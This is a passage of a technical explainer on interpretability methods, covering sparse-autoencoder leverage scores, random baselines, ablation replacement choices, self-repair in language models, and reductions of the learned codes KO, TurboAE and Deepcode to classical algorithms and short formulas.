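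Features can have equal leverage and still be indistinguishable. If we add a second copy of (1, 0) to the second code, all four leverages become 1/2 and R falls from 4/3 to 1. But the code is worse, because no decoder can tell the first feature from its copy.

### Learned dictionaries against random codes

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions. For each input, it picks these directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Its decoder matrix contains the whole list.

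Borobia and colleagues computed R for 40 released decoder matrices. Of these, 24 came from sparse autoencoders for the Qwen, Pythia and SmolLM2 language models, and 16 contained the output directions of neurons in another model, LFM2.5-350M. They rescaled every direction to length 1, because leverage depends on length, and drew a random code of the same shape for each matrix.

| Code | R | Standard deviation of leverage, relative to its mean |
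|---|---|---|
| 7 random codes of matching shape | 1.0000–1.0005 | 0.5–2.0% |
| 40 released decoder matrices | 1.0055–1.2018 | 9.0–46.9% |
| 10 autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model | 1.0038–1.0065 | 6.0–7.8% |

A random code comes close to the bound because every feature's direction is drawn in the same way. With thousands of features, every leverage ends up near d/F.

The comparison with random codes shows that a value of R near 1 is not evidence of learning. By this measure, the random codes are better arranged for linear readout than any of the released dictionaries, though the difference is small on average. Even in the worst case, a dictionary for layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, typical cross-talk is 1.66% of a feature's own signal, compared with 1.51% at the bound.

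Fitting a sparse autoencoder might produce uneven leverage whatever the input. The third row of the table gives the results of a test of this. The research group EleutherAI had released autoencoders for ten layers of SmolLM2-135M and for the same layers of a randomly initialised copy. Both sets of autoencoders were trained by the same recipe on the same data. R was between 1.0105 and 1.1351 for the trained model and was higher than for the random copy in all ten layers, so the fitting procedure alone doesn't explain the excess.

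Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess reflects what the model learned, but that could mean several things. For example, if a trained model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, a dictionary might inherit the imbalance whether or not its directions correspond to meaningful features. The method also has a weakness, which Borobia and colleagues point out. A direction that the autoencoder never uses still affects the leverage of all the others, so two autoencoders that behave identically can have different scores.

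R varied more with the layer than with the size of the dictionary. In Pythia-160m, R stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 as the number of directions increased from 4,084 to 65,536. Across four layers of Qwen3-1.7B, with the dictionary size fixed, R ranged from 1.006 to 1.185.

### How the training loss changed the code

Released dictionaries can't show how a particular training choice affects a code, so Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks. The task in the main experiment was to compute max(0, x) for each of 2d inputs, only a few of which were nonzero at a time, using a network with d hidden neurons. They trained some networks to minimise the squared error and others to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily.

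Besides R, the researchers calculated a frontier for each code. If features are either on or off, a linear readout with a threshold can detect every feature, whichever others are on, as long as the number of active features is below the frontier.

| | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 200 | d = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, squared error | 18.56 | 24.98 | 29.87 | 32.31 |
| R, fourth power | 1.0006 | 1.0003 | 1.0002 | 1.0001 |
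| R, random code | 1.0187 | 1.0099 | 1.0049 | 1.0025 |
| Frontier, squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Frontier, fourth power | 4.49 | 6.02 | 8.04 | 10.51 |
| Frontier, random code | 3.16 | 4.43 | 6.24 | 8.91 |

The code's linear readout was usable or not depending on the loss. With squared error, at least one feature became undetectable in some cases as soon as two features were active. Some features in these networks had much shorter directions than others. In an earlier set of runs with 50 neurons, the features' leverages ranged from 0.009 to 0.994 with squared error, so some features had almost a whole dimension and others almost nothing. With fourth-power error, the range was only 0.480 to 0.519.

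A poor linear readout didn't mean poor performance on the task. In those earlier runs, the networks trained on squared error had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the others.

R is nearly the same for the fourth-power codes and random ones, but the frontier differs. The advantage of training shrinks with width, from 42% at d = 50 to 18% at d = 400. Before training the widest networks, Borobia and colleagues predicted a frontier of 10.79 for the fourth-power loss, close to the measured 10.51. Every network trained for the same 50,000 steps, so they can't tell whether the advantage shrinks because of a real ceiling or too little training.

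The frontier describes the worst combination of active features, so a feature beyond it may still be readable in most cases. The experiments cover only one family of tasks and widths of at most 400, which is too little to predict how large the effect would be in a language model. Borobia and colleagues also did not test whether uneven leverage makes a dictionary worse at rebuilding activations or at changing a model's behaviour.

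### When agreement with an optimum is evidence

Agreement with a theoretical optimum is evidence of learned structure only if unstructured systems don't agree with it equally well. The same holds for other scores that researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When all the directions were equally common, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of the three found only 3. The fourth type recovered 99.9% of the directions, so recovering them was possible.

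On activations from real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed or restricted some parts at random values:

| | Random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

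One of these baselines is only partly random, because each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is enough for a direction to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any target. A high score for this baseline could therefore reflect some learning.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They had another language model describe what activated each feature, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the feature's activity. In many settings, especially with larger Pythia models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The features did differ in the range of words and word fragments that activated them. In trained networks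 this range was wider in later layers, but in random networks it stayed at one or a few.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning such comparisons into a statistical test by applying the same method to many randomised networks and counting how many score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is this count plus one, divided by the number of randomised networks plus one, so a p-value of 0.05 or less requires at least 19 randomised networks. The SmolLM2 comparison has only one random copy, and its ten layers are not independent, so this test could not give a p-value below 0.5. Chance still seems an unlikely explanation, because R hardly varied between the copy's layers and was higher in every layer of the trained model.

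## Removing parts of a network to see what it needs

A network may not use a learned structure, even one that no random code matches. The most direct check is to ablate, or disable, the structure and measure how much worse the network performs. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this with the study of brain lesions. Early researchers disabled artificial neurons at random and found that performance declined gradually. Disabling chosen neurons can show what they do, but the results are hard to interpret if each neuron helps represent several things.

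In the two-neuron sum network, for example, removing B changes nothing, although x + y is spread across both neurons.

### What to put in place of the removed part

The next layer's formula still needs a number from a disabled neuron, so the researcher has to choose one. Suppose that a neuron's activation is h = 10 + s, where s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the network outputs h − 10, which is s. The damage depends heavily on the replacement:

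| Replacement for h | Value | Average squared change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 101 |
| The mean | 10 | 1 |
| The value from another random input | 9 or 11 | 2 |

Replacing h with 10, the best constant, removes the information about s and raises the loss by 1. Setting h to zero raises the loss by 100 more than that, because the output becomes −10, which this network never normally produces. Replacing h with its value from another input raises the loss by 1 more than using 10 does, because the output then has the wrong sign half the time.

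In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the loss of information "deletion" and the extra damage from the replacement value "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they use gradient descent to find the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, a transformer whose components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, small networks applied at each position. They used the indirect-object identification task, in which the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as a value from another input. Most of the damage that the usual methods measure here therefore comes from the replacement value.

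A researcher can also take the replacement from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names, or put back the classical rule on which the designers based a learned part. Each form answers a different question:

| Replacement | Question | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the network work without this part's output? | Zero may be far from any normal activation |
| Mean | Does it matter that the activation varies between inputs? | The average may be a value that never occurs |
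| Value from another input | Does it matter that the value belongs to this input? | The value may contradict other activations |
| Value from a matched input | Does one chosen difference between inputs matter? | The value can still carry other useful information about the input |
| Best constant | How well can the network do with no information from this part? | Even the best constant may conflict with other activations |
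| Classical rule | Does the learned departure from the rule matter? | Other learned parts may depend on that departure |

The mean is a poor replacement for an activation that is always +1 or −1. If both values are equally common, the mean is 0, and a later layer that multiplies by it to compute an XOR gets 0, which represents neither bit. Replacing the activation with its value from another input is the same operation as an interchange intervention, but in an ablation the researcher measures how much performance drops instead of checking for a predicted new answer.

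Some ablations remove only part of what a component does. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes attention heads give equal weight to the current position and all earlier ones. The heads still pass on information but can no longer select which positions it comes from.

The value used to replace a removed part also affects which parts seem necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that preserving performance required keeping more components when the others were set to zero than when they were replaced with means.

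### The two learned stages that matter in a KO code

Putting back a classical rule is easiest when the designers built the network around one, as they did with KO codes. These are based on Reed–Muller codes, which build long codewords from shorter ones. Two words u and v of equal length are combined into u followed by u ⊕ v. For example, 01 and 11 give 01 followed by 10, or 0110.

*Recursive Decoding and Its Performance for Low-Rate Reed-Muller Codes* (2017) explains where this rule comes from. A Reed–Muller codeword lists the values of a polynomial over bits for every setting of its m variables. The order r is the largest number of variables that any term may multiply together. Every such polynomial f can be written as g ⊕ x₁h, where neither g nor h contains x₁ and h has order at most r − 1. When x₁ is 0, f equals g, so the first half of the codeword is u, the list of g's values. When x₁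 is 1, f equals g ⊕ h, so the second half is u ⊕ v, where v is the list of h's values. In the example, f is x₁ ⊕ x₂. Repeating the split eventually leaves words simple enough to write down directly.

Shekhar and colleagues studied KO(8,2), a code with eight variables and order 2 that encodes 37 message bits as 256 symbols. The code represents bits as +1 and −1, so u ⊕ v becomes the product uv. At each of six stages, the encoder outputs u followed by uv + g̃(u, v), where g̃ is a small learned network that acts on each position separately. Each g̃ has 2,241 parameters, for a total of 13,446. If every g̃ output 0, this would be the Reed–Muller encoder.

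To make the first of two simplifications to the encoder, the researchers encoded many random messages and recorded the inputs to each g̃. The inputs fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of the signs of u and v. An explanation of g̃ only has to cover inputs that occur, so they replaced each g̃ with a table of four constants, one per combination. They left the learned decoder unchanged, and the error rate was almost the same.

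Second, they started from the Reed–Muller encoder and its standard recursive decoder, due to Dumer, and put the learned stages back one at a time, from stage 8, which produces the final codeword, down to stage 3. Each encoder stage went back together with its two matching decoder networks. The error rate fell noticeably when they added stage 8 and again when they added stage 7, after which it matched that of the full KO code. Stages 6 to 3 made no significant difference. In stages 7 and 8, the values of g̃ are comparable in size to the product uv, which is ±1 in a Reed–Muller code, but in the other four stages they are close to zero.

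If stages 3 to 6 follow the classical rule, stage 7 receives only +1s and −1s, so four constants describe its g̃ exactly. Stage 8 also receives the real-valued outputs of stage 7, and Shekhar and colleagues count 12 constants for an exact description of both stages. But the inputs to stage 8 still fall into four clusters, so four constants are enough there too. Together, the two simplifications reduce the encoder's 13,446 parameters to 8 constants, and it performs very similarly with the learned decoder.

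Any function of two values u and v, each ±1, has the form a + bu + cv + duv. In the Reed–Muller rule, d is 1 and the other coefficients are 0. At stage 7, the constants let the learned rule also use a, b and c, so the transmitted number can depend on u and v separately as well as on their XOR.

The eight constants completely describe what training added to the encoder, but they are not evidence that training discovered a Reed–Muller code, because the designers built that structure in. *DeepPolar* (2024) describes the dependence on Reed–Muller methods as a limitation of KO codes. It presents a learned code of the same size, based on a broader classical family, that had fewer errors on a very noisy channel. KO's improvement over the Reed–Muller code with Dumer's decoder comes from the two stages that differ from the classical rule.

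Each step of the ablation changed the encoder and decoder together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Changing the encoder does seem necessary, because training the decoder's networks for an ordinary Reed–Muller encoder brought no benefit. The researchers also added the stages in only one order and did not report the opposite combination, in which stages 3 to 6 are learned and stages 7 and 8 are classical.

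The constants don't explain why the code works well either. The distances between codewords in KO codes are distributed much like those in a random Gaussian code, which the designers of KO codes took as a sign of quality. When Shekhar and colleagues replaced the eight constants with random numbers, the distribution kept a similar shape, so the shape is weak evidence of learning. The average distance was smaller than with the learned constants, which suggests that training spread the codewords out. But spreading them out is not enough, because in initial experiments with a smaller code, KO(4,2), an encoder trained to maximise the average squared distance did no better than the Reed–Muller code.

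The simplification covers only KO(8,2), and Shekhar and colleagues leave open whether it would work for KO(9,2). *HiKO* (2025) extends KO codes beyond order 2, where the inputs might not form such simple clusters.

### When other parts make up for the loss

In the KO code, the near-zero values of g̃ in stages 3 to 6 are separate evidence that those stages matter little. Without such evidence, an ablation that does little damage may mean that another part of the network has compensated for the one removed.

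McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model converts the final total into a score, or logit, for each possible next word. Researchers can therefore measure how much a layer adds directly to the logit of the model's preferred word. Without compensation, removing the layer should lower that logit by at least the same amount, and by more if later layers rely on the removed output.

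When McGrath and colleagues removed a layer from a model on 1,209 factual prompts, the preferred word's logit usually fell by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. For middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Some later attention layers raised the logit more than before, and late MLP blocks, which often lower it, lowered it less. Earlier researchers had suspected that this behaviour came from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout.

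Two simple mechanisms can hide a part's role. Suppose a part x normally carries the value u, and the output is x + f, where f is the contribution of a later part.

- In self-repair, f is normally 0 but becomes u if x is missing, so the output is always u.
- In erasure, f is always −x, so the output is always 0.

Removing x changes nothing in either case, but x normally supplies the whole output in the first case and none of it in the second.

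*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads across ordinary text. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model compensates for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

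Part of this compensation comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits get larger. Suppose removing a head takes 0.5 from a logit of 15, and rescaling then raises the result by 2%. The logit ends at 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair.

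The result also depends on what replaces the removed output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the words where it contributed most, the scale rose in 90.66% of cases when values from other inputs replaced its output, 98.75% with means and 100% with zeros. For another head, setting the output to zero could raise the correct word's logit even when the head had been helping to predict that word.

### When unrelated removals do the same damage

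A large drop in performance can also mislead, because the removed part may be necessary for almost everything the network does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each example, they used one of two methods to estimate how much each part contributed to the answer, and kept the top 10% of parts. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of the examples.

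They then set each circuit's activations to zero. For most tasks, this hurt performance more than removing a random set of the same size and type, which would usually count as evidence that the circuit matters. But they also removed the circuits for the other five tasks. The table gives the results for the two estimation methods:

| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
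| Typical share of an example's important parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit, compared with the other circuits | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent between examples but barely task-specific. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were much more task-specific, but they included only a small fraction of the neurons that the estimates picked out in any one example. Replacing activations with their means instead of zeros led to the same conclusions, so the choice of replacement doesn't explain them.

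The components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit did seem specific to addition. When they were removed, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. The choice of estimation method also affects which components are included in a circuit. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, whereas the circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%.

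### When an intervention activates a dormant pathway

Replacing the activation along one direction is more precise than removing a whole component, but it can create an effect that the network does not normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that outputs its input. The network computes three activations from an input x, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The first activation varies with x but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The third carries x to the output.

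Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in values from a run on 5. Copying h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Copying along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also changes the output to 5, because the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference in h₁ between the two runs has moved h₂ away from zero, although h₂ is always zero in a normal run.

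The researchers then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, also on indirect-object identification. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that represents which name comes first, and replaced its value with the one from a sentence with the names in the other order. If this worked, the model would prefer the wrong name. They searched in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream after that layer.

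A matrix turns the MLP block's 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, which later layers receive. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space therefore have no effect on the output. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, followed by the share of answers that switched. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed.

| What the researchers copied | MLP block | Residual stream |
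|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7%, 4.2% | 140.7%, 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that can affect later computation | 13.5%, 0.2% | 127.5%, 63.1% |
| All the activations | −8%, 0% | 123.6%, 54.8% |

For the residual stream, the second row includes only what affects the three attention heads mainly responsible for choosing the name. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect without the part that later layers ignore, and copying the whole block slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the block has learned.

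In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" because a genuine variable can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Even h₃ in the three-neuron network lies partly along such directions, because changes in h₂ can cancel its effect on the output. When they copied only the part of h₃ that can affect the output, the result was 1.8 instead of 5, and they concluded that this test would wrongly reject h₃.

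The figure of 1.8 depends on scaling. Makelov and colleagues define the operation for directions of length 1, and the shortened part of h₃ is less than 1 long. After rescaling, it gives 5, so h₃ passes the test. But the halfway direction then passes too, because its rescaled part is the same vector. Without rescaling, the halfway direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the 1.8 for h₃. The test therefore can't pick out h₃ in this network, which supports the broader objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles in their small example depend on the choice of coordinates, and that a rotation can exchange them.

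For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues' argument depends on how the network is divided into components. If h₁ and h₂ formed one component, copying both would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1. Similarly, copying the whole MLP block in GPT-2 did not change the answer. The block could still contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they consider this unlikely because they expect similar directions in many other MLP blocks.

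The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues consider switching only 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They point out that lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a consistent shift from a single component can matter even if it rarely changes the answer. For a second task, recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only reproduce the other fact's answer.

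The two groups mostly agree about what GPT-2 does. In their own search, Wu and colleagues switched about 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream after layer 8, and 4% by intervening on the MLP block. The groups disagree about whether to call the block's weak effect an "illusion", but neither concludes that the block normally carries the order of the names.

### A procedure for ablation tests

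1. Predict the damage before running the test, and choose the replacement value in advance. The prediction should distinguish rival algorithms. If a part carries one bit of a parity, replacing it with a random bit should change half of the outputs. If the network takes a majority vote of three random bits, it should change only a quarter.
2. Remove the structure, and in a separate run remove its complement, which is everything else of the same kind. The first run tests whether the network needs the structure, and the second tests whether the structure is enough. In KO(8,2), this means using the classical rule in stages 7 and 8 only, and then in stages 3 to 6 only.
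3. Compare the damage with that from random removals of the same size and type. KO(8,2) has 15 possible pairs of stages, so a researcher could test them all. For a single direction, the comparison should use random directions and move the activations equally far. In a language model, the researcher should also remove structures found for unrelated tasks, because many circuits in Li and Subramani's study beat the random sets but were not specific.
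4. If the damage is smaller than predicted, measure whether later parts changed their contributions, and remove those parts together with the structure. If an intervention along one direction succeeds, repeat it on the whole component and on only the part of the direction that later layers can use.

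## Replacing a learned part with an explicit algorithm

An ablation shows whether a network needs a part. Researchers can test whether an explanation of that part is sufficient by implementing it, substituting the implementation for the part and comparing error rates. In one such test, constants successfully replaced the learned stages of the KO encoder. The comparison should cover several levels and types of noise, because two systems can match under one condition and differ under another.

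### Freezing or retraining the other parts

After replacing the learned part, the researcher can freeze the rest of the system or retrain it, and the two choices can give opposite results. Suppose a formula for block 2 of TurboAE-binary gives the complement of the right parity, so every bit in that stream is wrong. A frozen decoder would misread the whole stream, but a retrained one could learn to invert the bits and make as few errors as before.

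Freezing the rest of the network tests whether the replacement fits the network as it stands, while retraining it tests whether some system containing the replacement can do the task equally well. Retraining is useful when the replacement differs harmlessly from the learned part, as with a complement, but it can also hide mistakes in an explanation, because the other parts learn to make up for them.

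In *Optimizing Serially Concatenated Neural Codes with Classical Decoders*, Clausius, Geiselhart and ten Brink (2022) replaced the neural decoder of another turbo autoencoder with a classical one. The autoencoder sends 64 message bits as 128 numbers. They then cut the classical decoder's memory and its number of rounds. Retraining the encoder to suit the reduced decoder lowered the error rate significantly, so a reader could not tell from the final error rate alone how badly the reduced decoder suited the original encoder.

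If the researcher retrains the network after swapping in the algorithm, the original network should get the same amount of extra training. Swapping in a random replacement instead, with the same retraining, gives a baseline.

### How the BCJR decoder works

The classical decoder in most of these tests is the BCJR algorithm, which Bahl, Cocke, Jelinek and Raviv published in 1974. It calculates the probability that each message bit is 1, given everything the receiver got.

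Take an encoder that sends the XOR of each message bit and the previous one, with a 0 before and after the message. It turns a two-bit message into the three bits u₁, u₁ ⊕ u₂ and u₂. Suppose that the received signals, taken one at a time, give probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 that these bits are 1. BCJR decodes u₁ like this:

1. The forward pass uses the first signal, which gives a weight of 0.4 to u₁ = 0 and 0.6 to u₁ = 1.
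2. The backward pass uses the other two signals and adds up the possibilities for u₂. If u₁ is 0, the weight is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. If u₁ is 1, it is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.
3. Multiplying the two passes gives 0.4 × 0.74 = 0.296 for 0 and 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.156 for 1. The probability that u₁ is 1 is therefore 0.156/0.452, or 35%.

The first signal alone favoured a 1, but the later signals reverse the decision.

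On a longer message, each pass moves along one bit at a time and keeps a weight for every state, which is a combination of the recent bits that still affect the encoder's output. An encoder with a five-bit window has 16 states, so the algorithm doesn't have to list all 2¹⁰⁰ messages. It needs only a table of the encoder's output for each state and new bit, so it also works for nonlinear rules. If the noise model is right, no decoder for a convolutional code has a lower bit error rate.

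A turbo code is harder to decode because bits that are neighbours in the original order are far apart in the shuffled one. The usual decoder therefore alternates between the two orders, running BCJR on each for several rounds. The result is usually good but not always optimal, so a learned decoder can do better.

### Swapping TurboAE's encoder and decoder

Mulgund and colleagues combined several formulas for TurboAE-binary's encoder with two decoders. One ran six rounds of BCJR using each formula's output table, and the other was TurboAE's neural decoder, which they fine-tuned for each new formula. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the noise is as strong as the signal, and every additional 3 dB halves the noise power.

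| Change | Effect on the error rate |
|---|---|
| Removing the special rules for the ends of the message | Negligible with either decoder |
| Replacing the nonlinear rules with affine ones, using solution 3 for block 3 | Lower with either decoder |
| The same, using solution 1 for block 3 | Higher with either decoder |
| Replacing the neural decoder with BCJR | Higher above 0.5 dB |

Solutions 1 and 3, two of the four affine rules listed earlier, are equally close to block 3, but solution 3 makes a better code than the network's own and solution 1 makes a worse one. How much a rule disagrees with the block therefore doesn't predict its effect on performance. Extra training of the neural decoder can't explain solution 3's advantage, because the advantage also appeared with BCJR, which involves no training.

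It is not obvious why solution 3 does better. Larger changes to the transmitted bits are easier to detect through noise, and flipping one message bit away from the ends of the message changes 13 transmitted bits with solution 3 and 12 with solution 1. But it changes 14 with solution 4, which did not perform best.

Mulgund and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear terms are not the main reason for TurboAE's performance and that training did not find the best possible encoder. They also point to a rule that outputs 15 ones and 17 zeros over its 32 inputs, rather than 16 of each. They attribute this imbalance to block 3, but according to their own formulas it is in block 1.

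The swaps do not show how good the neural decoder is, because BCJR is not optimal for a turbo code. Mulgund, Devroye and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Training of Deep Learned Turbo codes*, built an optimal decoder for 40-bit messages. It uses the junction tree algorithm, which groups bits that affect the same transmitted symbols so that it can add up the probabilities of all messages without listing them. When they adapted TurboAE-binary to 40-bit messages and then swapped in the optimal decoder, the error rate fell sharply. A similar network they trained on 40-bit messages from the start gained little, because its decoder was already close to optimal. Part of TurboAE-binary's gap may therefore come from its original training on 100-bit messages.

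### Random codes, recursive codes and heavy-tailed noise

A formula derived from a network may perform well only because most formulas of its type do. As a control, Mulgund and colleagues generated five random affine turbo codes with the same memory and decoded them with BCJR. The exact formulas for TurboAE's encoder and the affine versions with solutions 3 and 4 beat all five. This is only modest evidence that training found an unusually good code, because a code no better than the random ones would beat all five one time in six.

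The ranking changed when Mulgund and colleagues converted the codes to recursive systematic form, in which one stream is the message itself and the encoder feeds earlier results back into its calculation. TurboAE's convolutional layers could not have learned such a code. They proved that, for a two-stream code, the conversion changes only which codeword is assigned to each message, and keeps the same set of codewords, if flipping the newest message bit always flips the output of one of the streams.

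With BCJR, the conversion lowered the error rate for the exact formulas and for solutions 3 and 4, but solution 1 got even worse. Above 1.5 dB, the recursive versions of the exact formulas and solution 4 beat two standard turbo codes. But the standard codes have a memory of only two or three bits, while the recursive versions have four, and one of the random codes beat all of them after the same conversion. The success of the recursive versions is therefore not evidence that TurboAE had learned something special.

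In the last control, Mulgund and colleagues replaced the normally distributed noise with noise from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values much more often at the same variance. Without further training, TurboAE clearly outperformed the codes whose BCJR decoders still used the formula for normal noise, but those codes clearly outperformed TurboAE once their decoders used the correct distribution.

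The noise model strongly affects how much weight BCJR gives a received value. Suppose the transmitter sends +1 or −1, the noise has variance 1, and the receiver gets 5. Under normal noise, the odds in favour of +1 are about 22,000 to 1. Under the t-distribution, they are only 4.7 to 1, because a large error is plausible whichever value was sent. If BCJR assumes normal noise when the noise follows the t-distribution, one extreme value can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones.

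TurboAE's decoder was trained only on normal noise, but it probably gives extreme values less weight than the normal-noise formula does. Devroye and colleagues, who ran an earlier version of this test, took the decoder's robustness as a sign that it does not simply approximate BCJR. They also note that it uses a different network in each round and passes more numbers between rounds than BCJR does.

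### Reducing Deepcode to short formulas

Deepcode, the learned code for channels with feedback, first sends 50 message bits as −1s and +1s. It then sends two real-valued corrections for each bit, called "parity symbols". A recurrent network with 50 hidden units computes them from the message bit and the noise so far, which the feedback reveals. The whole system, including the decoder, has over 65,000 parameters.

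Zhou, Devroye and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Deepcode, a learned feedback code*, reduced it in three steps.

1. They shrank the network. Only about 13 of the 50 hidden units had large output weights, so they trained smaller networks from scratch, down to five units. They then set small weights in the encoder to zero, as long as this did not harm performance.
2. They traced how long each input matters, by changing one input and counting the steps at which the parity symbols changed by more than 5% of the largest change. In the five-unit network, a change of one standard deviation in a message bit's noise mattered for two steps, and the same change in a parity symbol's noise for one. In the original network, the figures were four and three.
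3. They approximated the dynamics. Three units depended only on the current bit and its noise, and two straight line segments described their combined effect well. The other two units responded to the previous step and usually cancelled each other out.

The resulting formulas for the two parity symbols are

c₁ = e₁n* − e₂(h₄ + h₅)

c₂ = −e₁n* − e₂(h₄ + h₅).

Here n* is the noise on the current message bit if that noise pushed the received value towards the wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. e₁ and e₂ are learned constants. The difference c₁ − c₂ is 2e₁n*, and the decoder can use it to estimate how much noise to subtract. The hidden units h₄ and h₅ are normally 1 and −1, so they add to zero. If noise on the parity symbols badly distorts the estimate, one of these units changes at the next step, and the sum of the next two parity symbols signals the correction.

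Zhou and colleagues wrote a similar formula for the decoder. Together the formulas have 43 parameters, which the researchers trained to minimise decoding errors, not to match Deepcode's outputs. The table compares them with the learned parts of the five-unit network:

| Encoder | Decoder | Errors per million bits at 0 dB | Errors per billion bits at 2 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 63.8 | 8.4 |
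| Formula | Network | 76.2 | 1.3 |
| Network | Formula | 75.0 | 5.4 |
| Formula | Formula | 76.0 | 0.57 |

At 0 dB the formulas make 19% more errors than the network. At 2 dB they make about one fifteenth as many, which is an excellent result for a code but means that they describe the network poorly. The mismatch also appears in plots of the parity symbols, where the network's response to noise became flatter and closer to a straight line as the channel improved, while the formula kept its bend. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a network trained on a good channel encounters too few errors to learn the right shape.

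The formulas also match the original Deepcode less closely than they match the five-unit network. Under extreme noise, a disturbance affected the original's parity symbols for six steps, but it affected those from the formulas for at most two.

#### The higher-order version

*Higher-order Interpretations of Deepcode, a Learned Feedback Code* (Zhou, Devroye and colleagues, 2024) presents a longer formula, based on a seven-unit network, to handle longer runs of bad noise. The researchers ran the short formulas and this network on the same messages with the same noise, and collected the bits that only the formulas got wrong. These errors formed two mirror-image groups, one for each value of the message bit. In both groups, strong noise of the same sign had hit the next two parity symbols and blocked the correction.

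They therefore added two terms that carry the correction one step further. They also made each term depend on the other's previous value, so that a correction for one bit would not spoil the next. The table gives the error rates at 0 dB for several encoders with the same learned five-unit decoder:

| Encoder | Errors per million bits |
|---|---|
| Short formula | 76.2 |
| Longer formula, without the link between the new terms | 13.7 |
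| Longer formula, with the link | 6.4 |
| Seven-unit network | 5.4 |

The decoder formula was harder to extend. Adding parity symbols from two further steps lowered its errors only from 74.7 to 29.1 per million, because a correction for one bit also shifted the estimates of its neighbours. A two-stage version, which first makes a rough estimate of each bit and then adjusts the neighbours in both directions, lowered the errors to 8.6 per million.

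The complete longer model has 90 parameters. It did better than the short formulas at low signal-to-noise ratios, but worse at 2 dB. It still did worse than the original Deepcode at −1 dB.

### Doing the task and describing the network

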